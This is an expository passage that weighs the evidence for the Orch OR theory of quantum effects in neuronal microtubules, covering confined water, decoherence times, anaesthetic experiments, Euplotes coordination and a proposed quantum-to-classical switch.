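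Echternach hopes that water in very narrow spaces protects quantum states. In one experiment, water in a gap of about 1.5 nanometres weakened electrical forces along the gap roughly thirteen times as much as ordinary water does. Neighbouring tryptophans in a microtubule are 1.3 to 1.8 nanometres apart. The similar distances are a reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence of protection because the water in the experiment lay between mineral sheets. Echternach acknowledges nobody has shown that water behaves the same way beside a protein.

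If direct measurements showed that every relevant superposition in an intact microtubule vanished within picoseconds, even the later version of Orch OR, which needs superpositions to last 10⁻⁷ seconds, would fail. Finding a superposition that lasted long enough would answer Tegmark's objection for that state, but researchers would still have to find the same state in a living neuron and show that it affects when the neuron fires.

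Ma and Wang propose comparing several anaesthetics at several doses. If Orch OR is right, the drugs should weaken quantum signals in microtubules in proportion to their power to make animals unconscious. So far only a computer model has shown that pattern. Ma and Wang also want researchers to record microtubule signals and brain waves together, and to publish their predictions before they start. Such a test would be much more informative than finding another drug that delays a reflex, particularly if it included similar molecules that do not cause unconsciousness.

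Even a perfect match would be evidence about consciousness more than cognition. An anaesthetised animal cannot solve problems, but neither can one deprived of oxygen, and that does not mean oxygen carries out reasoning. To show that quantum states contribute to reasoning, researchers would have to change those states without making the animal drowsy or altering its cells' ordinary chemistry, and then find that the animal did worse at a particular mental task.

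The best evidence that microtubules coordinate anything resembling a computation comes from *Euplotes*, a single-celled organism that walks on leg-like bundles of hairs. In experiments that Echternach describes, a drug that stabilises microtubules improved the organism's coordination, and one that disrupts them eliminated it. But the researchers modelled the organism's gait as a finite-state machine, which is far weaker than a Turing machine, and microtubules could link the legs mechanically without any quantum effects.

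Roeloffs and Tuszynski suggest that monitoring one's own performance switches the brain from quantum to classical processing. They predict that insight, confidence and effortless concentration should therefore vary with activity in the brain network involved in thinking about oneself. They also cite studies in which the mathematics of quantum probability predicts people's judgements better than a classical model does when the people are unsure. As they acknowledge, this mathematics can describe behaviour without any quantum process in the brain. The predicted link between brain activity and insight could also exist without a quantum process, so someone would need to measure the microtubules as well.

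Tuszynski co-wrote the 2002 reply to Tegmark and the 2023 paper on energy in microtubules. But he and Roeloffs say gravitational collapse lacks experimental support, and propose that known electromagnetic and chemical processes control the switch instead. If they are right, the brain uses only standard quantum mechanics, which a Turing machine can simulate, even if slowly.
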